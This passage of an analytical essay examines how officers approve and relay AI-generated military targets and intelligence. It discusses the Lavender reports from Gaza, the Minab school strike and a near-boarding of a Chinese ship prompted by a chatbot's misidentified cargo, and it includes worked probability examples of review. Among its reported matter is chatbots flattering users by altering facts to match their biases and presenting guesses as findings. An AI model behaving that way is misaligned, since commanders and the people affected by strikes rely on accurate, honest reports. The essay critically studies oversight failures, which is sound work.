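The Israeli military rejected the central claims. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) quotes its reply, in which the military called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources and denied that it was a list of people eligible for attack. The military also said that it uses no AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international law and the military's own further restrictions. UPI (2024) reported that a spokesman, Nadav Shoshani, also defended the use of the database.

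| | The officers' account | The military's account |
|---|---|---|
| What Lavender provides | Scores and names of suspected militants | Cross-referenced intelligence about known militants |
| Review of each target early in the war | For junior suspects, a check that the person was male | Independent examination by an analyst |
| Time per target | About 20 seconds, from one officer | No published figure |
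| Error rate | About 10 per cent, which the army knew of and accepted | No published figure |

Part of the disagreement may be less direct than it looks, because the military described what its directives require and the officers described what they did. An office could have had a rule requiring independent examination and ignored it in practice. The accounts also agree that Lavender's output was not a list of people eligible for attack, since in the officers' account too, a person became eligible only when an officer approved the name. They disagree about what that approval involved. They directly contradict each other, however, on whether Lavender estimated who was a militant and whether the army released officers from checking the evidence.

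The officers' evidence has limits. Fortune (2024) cautioned that nobody could verify the accounts of unnamed sources. The Guardian's report adds only a little because it draws on the same six people as +972's article, which had shared its interviews with the newspaper. The 20-second figure comes from one of them and concerns one kind of target at one stage of the war.

Kahn and colleagues write in a footnote to their study of West Point cadets that it is likely incorrect to read the reports as meaning that Israeli personnel spent only seconds deciding on each strike. Their caution is reasonable, because a strike also needs a location, a weapon, an estimate of civilian harm and someone to authorise it, which together take longer than 20 seconds. The 20-second figure describes only the step at which an officer accepted that a particular man was a militant. But that step matters most for whether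 he was a lawful target, and the later steps were based on its result, so spending longer on them would not correct a mistaken identification.

In December 2024, The Washington Post published its own investigation into Israel's use of AI in Gaza. It reported that an intelligence analyst vets the Gospel's recommendations and a senior officer adds those that pass to the target bank, which fits the military's description of its procedures. It also reported that senior Israeli officers debated the quality of AI-generated intelligence and whether the recommendations received enough scrutiny. That debate makes it harder to dismiss the six officers as a disgruntled few, though it does not confirm their figures.

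Both sides agree that Israel used software to process intelligence about suspected militants and that people approved the strikes. Opinio Juris adds that the military does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. There is fairly good evidence that some officers approved names in the first weeks of the war after a check that could almost never lead to refusal. The evidence of how common this was and how long it lasted is much weaker, and it cannot be used to estimate an average review time for Israeli strikes in general.

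There appears to be no public evidence of what the strike crews knew. Abraham's sources worked in intelligence and did not describe what pilots learned about how a target had been identified. A pilot may have received coordinates and a time, as the gun crew did. Some pilots may have known about Lavender in general without knowing that it had supplied a particular name. We can therefore learn something from the Gaza reports about how officers approved machine recommendations, but almost nothing about how that approval affected the people who dropped the bombs.

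### The strike on the school in Minab

The United States and Israel began their war against Iran on 28 February 2026. That morning a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran, while lessons were under way or teachers were starting to send pupils home. On 11 March, The New York Times (2026) reported that a US military investigation had preliminarily found that an American Tomahawk cruise missile hit the school and that outdated targeting data might have caused the mistake. Two sources also told Reuters (2026) that outdated data might have been the cause.

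Early reports put the death toll of the Minab school strike higher than later ones did. In March, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported at least 175 dead, and KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* gave Iranian state media's count of at least 168 children and 14 teachers. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the strike, put the toll at 165 or more. Boothby (2026), in *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack*, used 168. In April, after weeks of work to identify remains, Minab's prosecutor announced a final figure of 156, including 120 pupils and 26 teachers. Amnesty International USA's *Four Months After Horrific Minab School Airstrike, Accountability Delayed* (2026) similarly reports more than 150 dead, including 120 children. The prosecutor's count is the best available, although 168 is still widely cited.

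Satellite images described by KEYT, a Californian television station, show that in 2013 the school was part of the adjacent compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. By 2016, a fence separated the school from the base, and the school had its own entrance. An image from December 2025 shows dozens of people in the courtyard, apparently playing.

The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises a Los Angeles Times report that a US intelligence analyst recorded changes at the site in 2019. The analyst used a digital tool with no link to MIDB, the official database from which the US military develops its targets, so the note never reached commanders. MIDB dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Staff reviewed the building several times in later years, but nobody corrected the entry, and the strike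 relied on imagery that was seven years old.

Several reviews are safer than one if they are independent. If each of five independent reviewers has an even chance of catching an error, all five will miss it only once in 32 times. But if all five rely on the same wrong entry in the same file, the fifth is no more likely to catch the error than the first. The reviews in Minab's case seem to have been closer to the second kind.

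#### What part AI played

The Decoder cites earlier reports that the war was the first in which the US military used AI at scale to select targets. Anthropic's Claude, running inside the Maven Smart System, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. No published finding establishes that AI picked the school. People had classified the site as a naval facility long before Maven included a language model, and it could have reached the strike list without one.

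The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that Hegseth's office referred a question about AI's role to US Central Command, which ran the operation and declined to comment. In September, officials described the strike to Bloomberg News as a cascade of preventable failures, including gaps in the information about the site, cuts to the staff who work on protecting civilians, and overreliance on AI. They also said that President Trump had asked in the last days of February for an overwhelming air assault, which shortened the time for compiling targets.

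If Maven did recommend the school, it probably drew on the bad entry and so put old information into a new recommendation. A new target package looks current even when the photograph behind it is seven years old, and an officer who sees only the package has little reason to ask for the date. Reviewing a thousand targets for half an hour each would take 500 hours, which fifty qualified people could do in a long day. So real review was possible if there were enough qualified people. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career over two decades and that he could barely find people for it in 2017.

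#### Whether approval failed

The commander who approved the strike may have a defence. Commanders decide whether to attack, but they rely on intelligence agencies to tell them what a building is. If the official database described a naval facility and the only correction was in a tool that nobody in the chain of command could open, the commander may have considered the target properly and approved it on bad information. On this reading, the approval was genuine and the fault lies with those who left the databases unconnected. The US Government Accountability Office pointed out deficiencies in the system in 2020.

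This defence has weakened since March. In July, three sources told CNN that officials had bypassed repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence before using it, and that this contributed directly to the strike, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). CNN reported that the warnings came from the military's own intelligence systems, so officials had reason to doubt the intelligence even without the analyst's 2019 note. If CNN's sources are right, this part of the failure was the reverse of automation bias, because people overrode a correct software alert.

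US doctrine includes an optional process called target vetting, in which staff examine whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable, but it remains unclear whether Central Command carried it out. Because vetting is optional, an approval can meet every formal requirement even if nobody has checked the main fact it depends on. Shanahan saw no excuse for a command failing to verify its intelligence.

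The building had stood in the same place for years, and the United States chose the day the war began. Even if planners wanted to hit many sites at once, they could have left this one off the list until someone had looked at a recent image. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. In September, a UN fact-finding mission went further, finding reasonable grounds to believe that US forces had aimed at the school building itself and had acted recklessly, aware of a substantial risk that it was civilian. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than proof in a criminal court, but the mission's conclusion rules out the simplest alternative, that a missile strayed from a legitimate target next door.

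Forensic Architecture, a research group at Goldsmiths, University of London, concluded that US forces could have reassessed the target before they carried out later strikes that day. It put the first strikes at about 11:22, and Iranian news outlets were reporting the destruction of a girls' school by 13:47. Accounts of the number and timing of the missiles conflict, and the later strikes may have followed a plan that commanders approved the night before. But if anyone approved a new strike on the site that afternoon, the unlinked database would not explain that decision.

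Most likely, approval failed, probably at more than one desk, and bad information made the failure easy. It is harder to say whether this was rubber-stamping. It was rubber-stamping if an officer clicked past a warning about old imagery because there were hundreds more to clear, but not if the officer weighed the warning against the plan and went ahead, terrible as that judgment would be. The reports do not show which happened, who overrode the warnings, or whether the approving commander knew of them.

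The Pentagon's findings might answer this. KEYT reported that independent investigators gave their findings to Central Command in April, and that in July an official said the delay was due to a need for further examination, because the failures went back years and involved several layers. In November the Pentagon still described the investigation as ongoing and had not formally accepted responsibility, though it has begun changing its targeting software. At a congressional hearing in September, witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to guarantee control of AI-enabled decisions, according to Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

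These accounts contain almost nothing about the sailors who launched the missile. A Tomahawk flies to coordinates that planners load in advance, so the launch crew, like the gunners at the battery, did not need to know what stood there. It is not public whether anyone told them how old the image was or whether software had proposed the target.

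## How the machine's part drops out of the order

The gun crew in the earlier example could not tell from their order that software had picked out the building. Suppose a gunner learns this a month later and asks the major why nobody mentioned it. The major may have hidden it, or may have left it out because orders do not explain how anyone reached a decision. Or the major may not have known, because the analyst used the system and passed on only the word "confirmed".

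### Concealment, omission and ignorance

An officer conceals the machine's part when he or she knows that a machine proposed the content of an order and tries to stop others from finding out. A major might delete the software's name from a target file and tell the battery commander that the intelligence section had worked on it all night. Officers have some reason to do this, since in several experiments people trusted work less after learning that AI had helped with it. Small Wars Journal's *GenAI.mil* (2026), an essay on chatbots in the US military, cites a study by Anthropic in which many employees hid their use of AI at work. Some feared that AI would replace them, while others finished routine tasks quickly and idled for the rest of the day. An officer may worry more about seeming unable to do the job without help.

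In a case of omission, the officer knows the machine played a part and would say so if asked, but the order has no place for it. The standard US Army operation order has five paragraphs, which cover the situation, the mission, its execution, supply and support, and command and communications. It also includes the commander's intent, which explains the purpose of the operation, but the format doesn't require the staff to say how they came to believe that the enemy was in the village, or who first suggested the route. Orders don't credit the captain who drafted them either, so leaving out the software follows an old custom.

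Sometimes an officer does not know that someone on the staff used the system. The major in the gun-battery example probably did not know. But a major who suspects that the staff are using a chatbot, and deliberately avoids asking in order to deny it later, deserves much the same blame as one who conceals it.

| | Concealment | Omission | Ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the relaying officer know? | Yes | Yes | No |
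| Answer if a subordinate asks whether software proposed the order | A lie or an evasion | "Yes" | "Not as far as I know" |
| Who is mainly at fault | The officer | Whoever sets the format of orders | Whoever passed on the content without saying where it came from |
| What would help | Records the officer cannot alter, and less to lose by being open | A line in the order for the software's role | A label that stays with the content from the first screen onwards |

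The battery receives the same location, time and signature in every case. Asking the major would reveal an omission, but it would not distinguish a major who is lying from one who does not know, because both would answer no.

A remedy for one problem can also make another worse. If the army adds a line to its order form for AI involvement, officers who used to leave this information out will fill it in. But officers who want to hide the AI's involvement, or don't know about it, will leave the line blank. The crew may then take the blank line to mean that no machine was involved, which they would not have assumed from the old form.

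A single order can involve both concealment and ignorance. If an analyst hides the use of the software from the major who signs the order, neither the major nor anyone below the major will know about it. Investigators who questioned only the major would find an honest officer and might stop there.

### The report on the Chinese ship

The clearest public case of ignorance comes from the Iran war. In spring 2026, an intelligence report circulated across the US military warning that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, citing four people familiar with the episode.

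The report came from an analyst at US Special Operations Command, which oversees the special operations forces of all the services. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) summarises CNN's account of how the analyst produced it. Using information from the command's Pacific headquarters in Hawaii, the analyst entered intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other transmissions) from government databases, and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as an official intelligence report, and sent it out.

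US forces began preparing to intercept the ship. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes CNN's article, in which two sources said that armed personnel were getting ready to board the ship, and one of them and a third source said that military planes were in the air. Officials looked harder at the report only just before the operation. They discovered that the analyst had produced it with AI's help and that the chatbot had got the cargo wrong, and they called off the boarding.

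One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". The second claim is that person's guess at how China would have reacted to a boarding that never happened. Even without the risk of war, the mistake was serious, since armed Americans were about to board a foreign ship because a chatbot had misidentified its cargo.

The analyst's report was not an order, so nobody had a duty to act on it, and officials were free to question it until the last minute, as they eventually did. But it led commanders to order the boarders to get ready and the aircrews to take off. The commanders apparently believed that they were acting on ordinary intelligence. Even a commander who habitually told subordinates about AI could not have told the boarding party about it, because information about the machine's part had been lost before anyone gave an order.

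### What made the report look reliable

Some of the report's credibility came from its format. Schuler (2026) writes in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* that the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. A reader could infer from the layout that somebody had gathered and weighed the sources. That inference used to be fair, because people who could write a proper intelligence report had usually learned to do the work behind it, and doubts could surface during the hours it took to write. A chatbot can put any finding into the format in seconds, whether or not it is true, so the format is now much weaker evidence that anyone did the work.

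Readers who saw that the report came from Special Operations Command could assume that the analyst who wrote it had training and access to secret material, and considered the finding solid enough to send. The analyst did have that access, and nobody has suggested that the underlying intercepts were fake. But readers could not tell whether the analyst had judged the cargo independently or only passed on the chatbot's judgment.

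The error came from the first use of AI. The second put the chatbot's answer into the standard format, which added no evidence but removed the clues to its origin that might have led someone to check it. If the analyst had forwarded the answer unchanged, officials would have known at once that it came from a chatbot, and some of them would probably have asked to see the intelligence about the manifest.

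In August, a month before CNN's story, the head of Special Operations Command, Frank Bradley, complained to a symposium about a similar problem with deepfakes. He said he had been "plagued by my own staff hijinks" with AI, and that people outside the inner circle probably could not tell the difference, Defense One (2026) reported. Nothing connects his remark to the ship. But if staff can fool colleagues with a fake video as a joke, an official can hardly expect to recognise a machine-written report by reading it.

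Intelligence officers left out the origin of their claims long before chatbots. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former US Air Force intelligence officer who now directs a wargaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution, discussed the ship case in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026). She said that bad intelligence officers have never briefed others on the uncertainty in their data, or even asked where it came from. In her view, AI makes it much easier to be confident in an assessment and much harder to see its sources. That seems right, because a careless analyst without a chatbot would at least have had to find the intercepts and would have known which ones the claim depended on.

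### What remains unknown about the ship

CNN could not establish what the ship was really carrying. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) adds that CNN did not specify where the ship was going. It is unclear whether the analyst used a commercial chatbot or one built for the government. A former senior US official told CNN that the government's tools are not necessarily very different from commercial ones, so the choice may affect accuracy less than it affects security and whether the military has a record of what the analyst asked.

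CNN's sources were anonymous, and neither the Pentagon nor the Pacific headquarters responded to its questions. Many other outlets carried the story, but they were repeating CNN, so their reports do not corroborate its account.

Keating points out that CNN's report does not show exactly how the analyst used AI to reach the conclusion, or how officials found the error, but he thinks the incident looks like a textbook example of automation bias. Whether it is one depends on what else the analyst could see. If the manifest intelligence plainly described machine tools and the analyst accepted "nuclear components" anyway, this was automation bias. If the entry was only a vague trade description, the analyst may have had no evidence contradicting the chatbot, and the fault would then be presenting a guess as a finding.

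Nobody appears to have reported publicly why the analyst did not make the AI's role clear, or what the boarding party knew. The analyst may have hidden the AI's role, or filled in a standard form that had no field for it.

The conditions that allowed the mistake are widespread. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* quotes a Pentagon strategy memo that promises AI models to all the department's personnel "at all classification levels". CNN found that organisations within the military and the intelligence agencies use different systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying what AI produces, according to Schuler. An officer who receives a report from another command therefore cannot assume that that command's analysts check a chatbot's answers as the officer's own staff would. The Pentagon's principles for responsible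 AI require military AI systems to be traceable, but officials traced the ship report to a chatbot only after aircraft were already flying.

### Options the officer never sees

An officer who knows the software's role can still overlook what the software left out. If the flag in the gun-battery example had listed "clinic, 15 per cent" beside "command post, 78 per cent", the analyst would have known what to look for in the video clips.

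Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist who supports Special Operations Command, argues in *The Triage Trap* (2026) that this kind of filtering is a separate danger from automation bias. A commander with automation bias can still see the other plausible targets. In the triage trap, the system shows the commander only one "best" target to approve or reject. Talbert argues that military doctrine does not address this problem because it sets out who may decide but assumes that this person can see the options.

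His distinction matters for what training can achieve. Suppose a system shows an acceptable option in 80 cases out of 100, and an officer chooses it nine times in ten when it appears. The officer gets an acceptable plan in 72 cases, and perfect judgment would raise this to 80. In the other 20, the officer can do well only by rejecting every option shown and asking for more, which is hard to justify when each one looks reasonable and time is short.

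Talbert gives an example from a training exercise in which he played on the enemy side. His team's AI system was monitoring a hotel's surveillance cameras to follow a role-player from the other side. The man left by a side exit with his head down and in a simple disguise. The system matched him poorly, so it ranked that camera's feed below feeds with more confident matches. The analysts missed him because the system had given them little reason to look at that feed, not because they had misjudged the footage. An analyst rewound the footage and recognised him by his uneven walk only after another sensor suggested that he had left the building.

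Talbert offers this single anecdote as an illustration. It ended well because the system had kept the footage and a second sensor prompted someone to search it. He adds that a capable enemy can learn what a system ranks highly and exploit that knowledge, citing open-source accounts of Chinese exercises in the Gobi Desert in which decoy artillery drew the opposing side's strikes away from the real guns.

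Filtering alone is a weak objection to software, because human staffs filter options too. A commander who asks for plans to cross a river will see perhaps three and never hear about the dozen that a captain dismissed. No commander could read every intercept or watch every camera, so someone or something has to choose. Important information can also go missing without any AI filter, as The Decoder showed with the analyst's note about the Minab school.

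How easily an officer can find out what is missing depends on whether a captain or software made the recommendation. The commander can ask the captain which plans were dropped and why, and the captain will usually remember. With software, the answer depends on whether its designers made it keep the rejected options and let staff see them. A well-designed system could do better than the captain by storing every rejected option with its score. A system that displays only the recommended option does worse, and an officer using it may sincerely tell subordinates that there was no alternative.

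Talbert wants doctrine to specify when a system must show competing explanations, other targets or its own uncertainty, even if this takes longer. He would relax these rules for missile defence, where seconds count, and apply them to deliberate strikes. He also proposes that whoever authorises a strike first state in one sentence why the target qualifies. This could stop some unthinking approvals, but an officer could still write a convincing justification without having seen any other target. Talbert accepts that checks at the moment of approval cannot fully prevent the trap if the system was never required to show more than its recommendation.

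Chatbots can also narrow the options by giving users what they seem to want. Liu reports in *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield* that PLA Daily, the Chinese military's newspaper, warned in June 2026 that AI models may alter facts to match a user's biases and even endorse obvious errors. Small Wars Journal similarly says that American generals now have a personal "yes man" on call. It cites an Army War College study which found that the Army's senior leaders tend to be less willing than the general population to seek out opposing views.

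If a general asks a chatbot whether the enemy will attack from the north, and it gives reasons to think so, the general may count the answer as independent support. But the idea came from the general, and the chatbot may have left out reasons to expect an attack from the south. A staff that receives the resulting order, even with an honest note that AI supported the assessment, would think two sources had agreed when there was only one.

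### What commanders have said about their own use

Few senior officers have publicly described how they use chatbots. The best-known remarks come from Major General William "Hank" Taylor, then the acting commander of the US Eighth Army in South Korea, who spoke to reporters at an Army conference in October 2025. "Chat and I are really close lately," he said, according to DefenseScoop's *Eighth Army commander eyes generative AI to inform how he leads*. He said he was trying to build models to help him and his soldiers make individual decisions, including personal ones that affect his organisation and its readiness. He also said his command regularly used AI to predict supply needs, and spoke enthusiastically about using it for weekly reports and intelligence.

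Some coverage then accused Taylor of making military decisions with ChatGPT. According to The Blaze's *US Army says it is not replacing 'human decision-making' with AI*, the Eighth Army's press office responded that he used no AI tools to make personnel, operational or command decisions, and that his remarks were about learning and exploration. The office said he had experimented with publicly available tools and explored language models approved by Army headquarters.

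Taylor's original words fit this explanation reasonably well, since he never said that a chatbot had written an order or chosen a course of action. But the explanation leaves a good deal open. The press office also said that operational and personnel decisions remain the "sole responsibility of commanders and their staff", which would be true even if a chatbot had drafted every one of them. A general's staff may also use AI when the general does not. If Taylor signed a supply order that his logistics staff had built around an AI forecast, he would have used no AI tool himself.

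Routine paperwork probably offers more examples than combat orders. An essay in Small Wars Journal reports that leaders across the US armed forces use chatbots to help write evaluations, award citations, counselling statements and memos. Its evidence is little more than a web search, though the claim is easy to believe. The retired Army helicopter pilot who wrote it recalls that his own first award for completing a posting arrived two years late and was clearly another officer's citation with the name changed, though the signature presumably looked genuine.

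Public remarks like Taylor's cannot show how common concealment is, because officers who hide their use of chatbots do not tell reporters. The reaction to him may have made officers less open. He volunteered that he used a chatbot, and within about a week his press office explained that he did not use one to command.

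## What a subordinate can infer from an officer's endorsement

The gun crew could take the major's order to mean that the major has the authority to give it, has judged whether to give it, and has evidence for it. If the order is authentic, the crew can count on the authority. They have to infer the judgment and the evidence, because the order would look the same without them.

The care an officer takes in judging a target is also separate from the quality of the evidence. A major may think hard about a strike but have only a one-line summary to go on, and so may be about to shell a clinic. Another may sign the order for a sound strike without judging the target at all, because they never opened the thick, accurate intelligence file that supports it.

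Oktenli's *Military AI*, an opinion article about confidence scores, argues that when a person defers to a score they cannot interpret, the machine has effectively made the decision and "the human supplied a signature". Oktenli calls this a migration of authority, but it seems more accurate to say that only the judgment has moved. The major can still cancel the strike and the crew must still obey, so the crew sees no difference.

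An officer can also judge one part of an order and take the rest as given. In a case that did not involve AI, an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade on 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia. The intended target was the headquarters of a Yugoslav military supply agency about 300 metres away. Tenet, then director of the CIA, told Congress that an intelligence officer had the supply agency's street address and worked out its position from three maps, using a land navigation technique that gives only an approximate location (*DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing*, 1999).

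Deputy Defense Secretary Hamre (1999) testified at the same hearing. In *Inadvertent Bombing of the Chinese Embassy in Belgrade, Yugoslavia, May 7, 1999*, he listed what senior officers ask before they approve a target: whether it is legitimate, what role it plays for the enemy, and how to limit unintended damage. They did not normally ask how an analyst had located it. He said the bomber crew did exactly what it was told. A crew member who inferred that senior officers had judged the target would have been right, but those officers had judged whether to bomb the agency and assumed that somebody else knew which building it was in.

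### When it is reasonable to trust the rest

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes two main views on when a listener is justified in believing what someone says. Reductionists think the listener needs positive reasons to consider the speaker reliable, and some require reasons specific to the speaker, the kind of subject, and the occasion. Non-reductionists think people may believe what they hear unless they have a reason to doubt it.

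A non-reductionist would let the crew trust the major by default. A reductionist would ask for reasons, and the crew usually have some. They know that majors receive training and can see intelligence that gunners can't, and that the army's procedures call for somebody to review a target. (Military law also presumes that orders are lawful, but this does not make the facts behind them true.)

Both kinds of trust can collapse quickly. In *Experts*, a paper on how laypeople can choose between specialists, Goldman (2001) imagines someone resting in a parked car with closed eyes while a stranger describes the passing traffic. The listener can reasonably believe the stranger until they look up and see that the stranger is blindfolded. A crew who learned that the major had seen only the words "command post, confirmed" would be in much the same position. Until they learn this, they have no reason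 to doubt the major, but their lack of doubt doesn't make the major any better informed.

An order is also an odd kind of testimony, because "fire on this grid reference at 05:40" is neither true nor false. The crew infer that the building is a military target because they assume the major would not otherwise order the shot. Some philosophers hold that telling people something gives them an assurance, which helps to justify their belief. Nobody can give an assurance unintentionally, so a bare firing order would not assure the crew of anything about the building. If a gunner asked about the building and the major answered, "It's a command post, I've been through the file", the major would be giving that assurance.

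Critics of this view point out that someone who overhears an assurance has as much reason to believe it as the person addressed. They are probably right that an assurance adds nothing to the evidence by itself. But the gunner's question would still be useful, because a major who had not reviewed the file would have to admit that, review it, or lie.

An officer's rank can mislead a subordinate about what the officer knows. According to one theory, an expert's word should replace the listener's own reasons on a subject the expert knows more about. A major has the right to command, but may know less about how a particular building is used than the analyst does, or than a driver who passed it last week and saw ambulances outside. A driver who dropped the doubts raised by those ambulances because a major had signed the order would be mistaking rank for knowledge.

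### A worked example

Suppose a decision-support system makes 1,000 target recommendations, of which 10 per cent are wrong. Suppose also that an officer reviews them properly, with the necessary time, access, competence and freedom to refuse, and approves 95 per cent of the right ones and 20 per cent of the wrong ones.

| | Right targets approved | Wrong targets approved | Share of approved orders that are wrong |
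|---|---|---|---|
| Officer approves everything | 900 | 100 | 10% |
| One officer reviews | 855 | 20 | 2.3% |
| Two officers review independently | 812 | 4 | 0.5% |

The battery commander can ask for a drone to look at a building before the guns fire, but this takes time, so the commander asks only when the risk of a wrong target exceeds 5 per cent. That rule makes sense if a wrong strike is twenty times as bad as a delay and the drone always reveals a mistake. A commander who assumes that the major reviewed the target puts the risk at 2.3 per cent and fires without checking. If the major approves everything, the true risk is 10 per cent, twice the threshold, and the commander has skipped the drone only because of a mistaken belief about what the major does before signing.

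In practice the commander will not be certain whether the major reviews the recommendations. On these figures, the risk stays below 5 per cent only if the major really reviews at least 68 per cent of them. A major who is usually conscientious, but approves a third of the list without review on busy days, leaves enough errors to justify using the drone.

Goldman measures what an opinion is worth by comparing how likely someone is to endorse a claim if it is true with how likely that person is to endorse it if it is false. For the reviewing major the ratio is 95 to 20, or 4.75. The odds that a recommendation is right start at 9 to 1, and this major's approval raises them to about 43 to 1. For a major who approves everything the ratio is 1, so the odds stay at 9 to 1.

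Rejecting some recommendations does not by itself improve the ratio of right targets to wrong ones. A major who rejects 200 of the 1,000 at random, perhaps to look diligent, approves 720 right targets and 80 wrong ones, so 10 per cent of the orders are still wrong. Rejections are a sign of review only if the major is more likely to reject a wrong target than a right one, though a commander who has seen the major reject targets would naturally assume that review had taken place.

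Five per cent is a lenient threshold for a strike that might kill patients. A commander with a limit of 1 per cent would still send the drone after one real review, but not after two, because they would then believe the risk was only 0.5 per cent.

### Several approvals of one machine output

If the legal adviser and the major both approve everything, their approval makes the people in the building no safer, and the true risk remains 10 per cent. A commander who counts them as two independent reviewers underestimates that risk about twentyfold, compared with a little over fourfold with one supposed reviewer.

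The 0.5 per cent figure holds only if the second reviewer is as good at catching errors the first missed as at catching any others. Goldman's counterexample is a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. A thousand followers who agree with the guru add no evidence, even if the guru is usually right. The same goes for what Goldman calls a "non-discriminating reflector", someone who may sometimes disagree with the guru but is just as likely to agree when the guru is wrong as when the guru is right. In a headquarters, the software can be the guru, and an officer who endorses its recommendations in this way adds no evidence that they are right.

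Most real reviewers are better than that but still far from independent. Suppose both officers read the same file, with the same nine-day-old satellite image. The 20 errors that got past the first officer are mostly buildings that look like command posts in that file, so the second officer might catch two of them instead of 16. That leaves 18 wrong targets among about 830, or 2.2 per cent, which is hardly better than after one review. The second officer would also have rejected about 43 sound targets.

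Goldman describes two ways a second opinion can add something. The second person can reach the conclusion by a separate route, like another eyewitness, or can test the first person's reasons against objections the first never considered. The staff officer in the gun-battery example does neither by copying "command post, confirmed" into a fire plan. The officer could instead order a new image, or ask the analyst what else would bring cars to a building at night.

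Separate routes are not enough if the reviewers have no skill at finding errors. Two officers who each toss a coin are independent, but together they would approve 225 right targets and 25 wrong ones, so 10 per cent of the approved targets would still be wrong. Wright (2024) makes the general point in *The Value of Independence between Experts*, arguing against a proof by the philosopher Finnur Dellsén that more autonomous experts are more reliable when they agree. The proof assumes that a closely connected group and an autonomous group are equally likely to agree on a true claim. Since the connected group agrees more often overall, its extra agreement would all have to be on false claims, and Dellsén gives no reason to expect this.

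Wright argues that independence is valuable for the range of criticisms it lets a group bring to a claim. If he is right, a lawyer and an image analyst discussing a target together may catch more errors than two image analysts with the same training working in separate rooms. An army that wants its approvals to be stronger evidence should care more about what each reviewer can notice than about how many reviewers there are.

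The embassy bombing shows how several checks can amount to a single check. At three CIA meetings to review the target, nobody discussed how the officer had located it, and Tenet said the mistake "took on the mantle of fact". Reviewers at European Command and the Pentagon's Joint Staff then compared the coordinates on the target sheet with coordinates that an analyst had put into a database, which Tenet called circular. A separate check for nearby embassies and hospitals found nothing, because every database still listed the Chinese embassy at its old address four miles away.

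An intelligence officer with no responsibility for the target did have separate information. He heard about the target by chance and remembered that the agency's headquarters was a block away. He telephoned the task force in Naples three days before the strike and raised the matter again on the day, but the aircraft was already on its way. Hamre told Congress that senior officers would have questioned the location if the target folder had described the analyst's method.

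People may also rely on a check that does not exist. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's investigation of the Minab strike, which found that some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence about the site. Maven did not flag it, and Palantir told Bloomberg that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in it. This is consistent with CNN's report of ignored warnings if the warnings came from other software. Bloomberg also reported that Central Command's team for limiting civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and that no specialist in civilian harm reviewed the site. An officer who remembered the old team might easily have assumed that it had reviewed the site.

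According to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, human reviewers working from old information were unlikely to question the target unless they compared new satellite photographs with earlier ones.

Reviewers may check less carefully because they rely on each other, even if nobody is lazy. Suppose the analyst and the major both follow the 5 per cent rule. The major believes that the analyst reviewed the target, puts the risk at 2.3 per cent and signs. The analyst expects the major to review it, also predicts that 2.3 per cent of the final orders will be wrong, and confirms the flag without studying it. Both approve everything, and 10 per cent of the orders are wrong. A third reviewer could make this worse, because the other two would have one more person to rely on.

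### Whether a good officer's record carries over

Soldiers who have served under a major for a year can reasonably object that their trust is not blind, because they have watched the major's decisions turn out well. A crew that questioned every order from a good officer would mostly waste time. Reviewers in 1999 could have made the same argument. According to Hamre, American forces attacked more than 900 targets in the campaign, and the embassy was the only one they misidentified in this way while preparing the target. Goldman also suggests that past performance may be a layperson's best evidence about an expert.

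But a track record is evidence about the process that produced it. The CIA put this target package together on its own, which it did not normally do and which Tenet described as precedent-setting. The reviewers' good experience with other packages was therefore a poor guide to this one, which reached them as just another target to review.

When a major begins to relay a system's recommendations, the crew still have good general reasons to trust the orders but no way to see that they are now produced differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a pair of similar cases from the philosopher Sanford Goldberg, in which Wilma has long known Fred to be reliable. In one case, Fred tells her something he knows. In the other, he makes up a story for the first time in his life, and it happens to be true. Fred sounds the same and Wilma is equally careful in both cases, but she seems to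 gain knowledge only when Fred has it. The major is not inventing anything, but the crew, like Wilma, cannot detect the change.

The major's record may also cover less than the crew suppose. Goldman explains that laypeople can judge an expert when a claim that only experts could assess becomes easy for anyone to check. Few people can predict an eclipse, for example, but anyone can see whether it happens. Similarly, the crew find out whether a bridge the major called safe holds their trucks when they drive across it. But they rarely learn what was inside a building they shelled from several miles away, so the major's reputation may rest mostly on claims about bridges and ammunition, and very little on identifying targets.

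This argument is hardest to make when the system is more accurate than the officer. Suppose the major, working unaided, misjudges 10 per cent of targets everywhere, while the system is excellent in open country and poor in towns.

| Wrong targets | Open country (900 targets) | Town (100 targets) | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major's own judgment | 90 (10%) | 10 (10%) | 100 (10%) |
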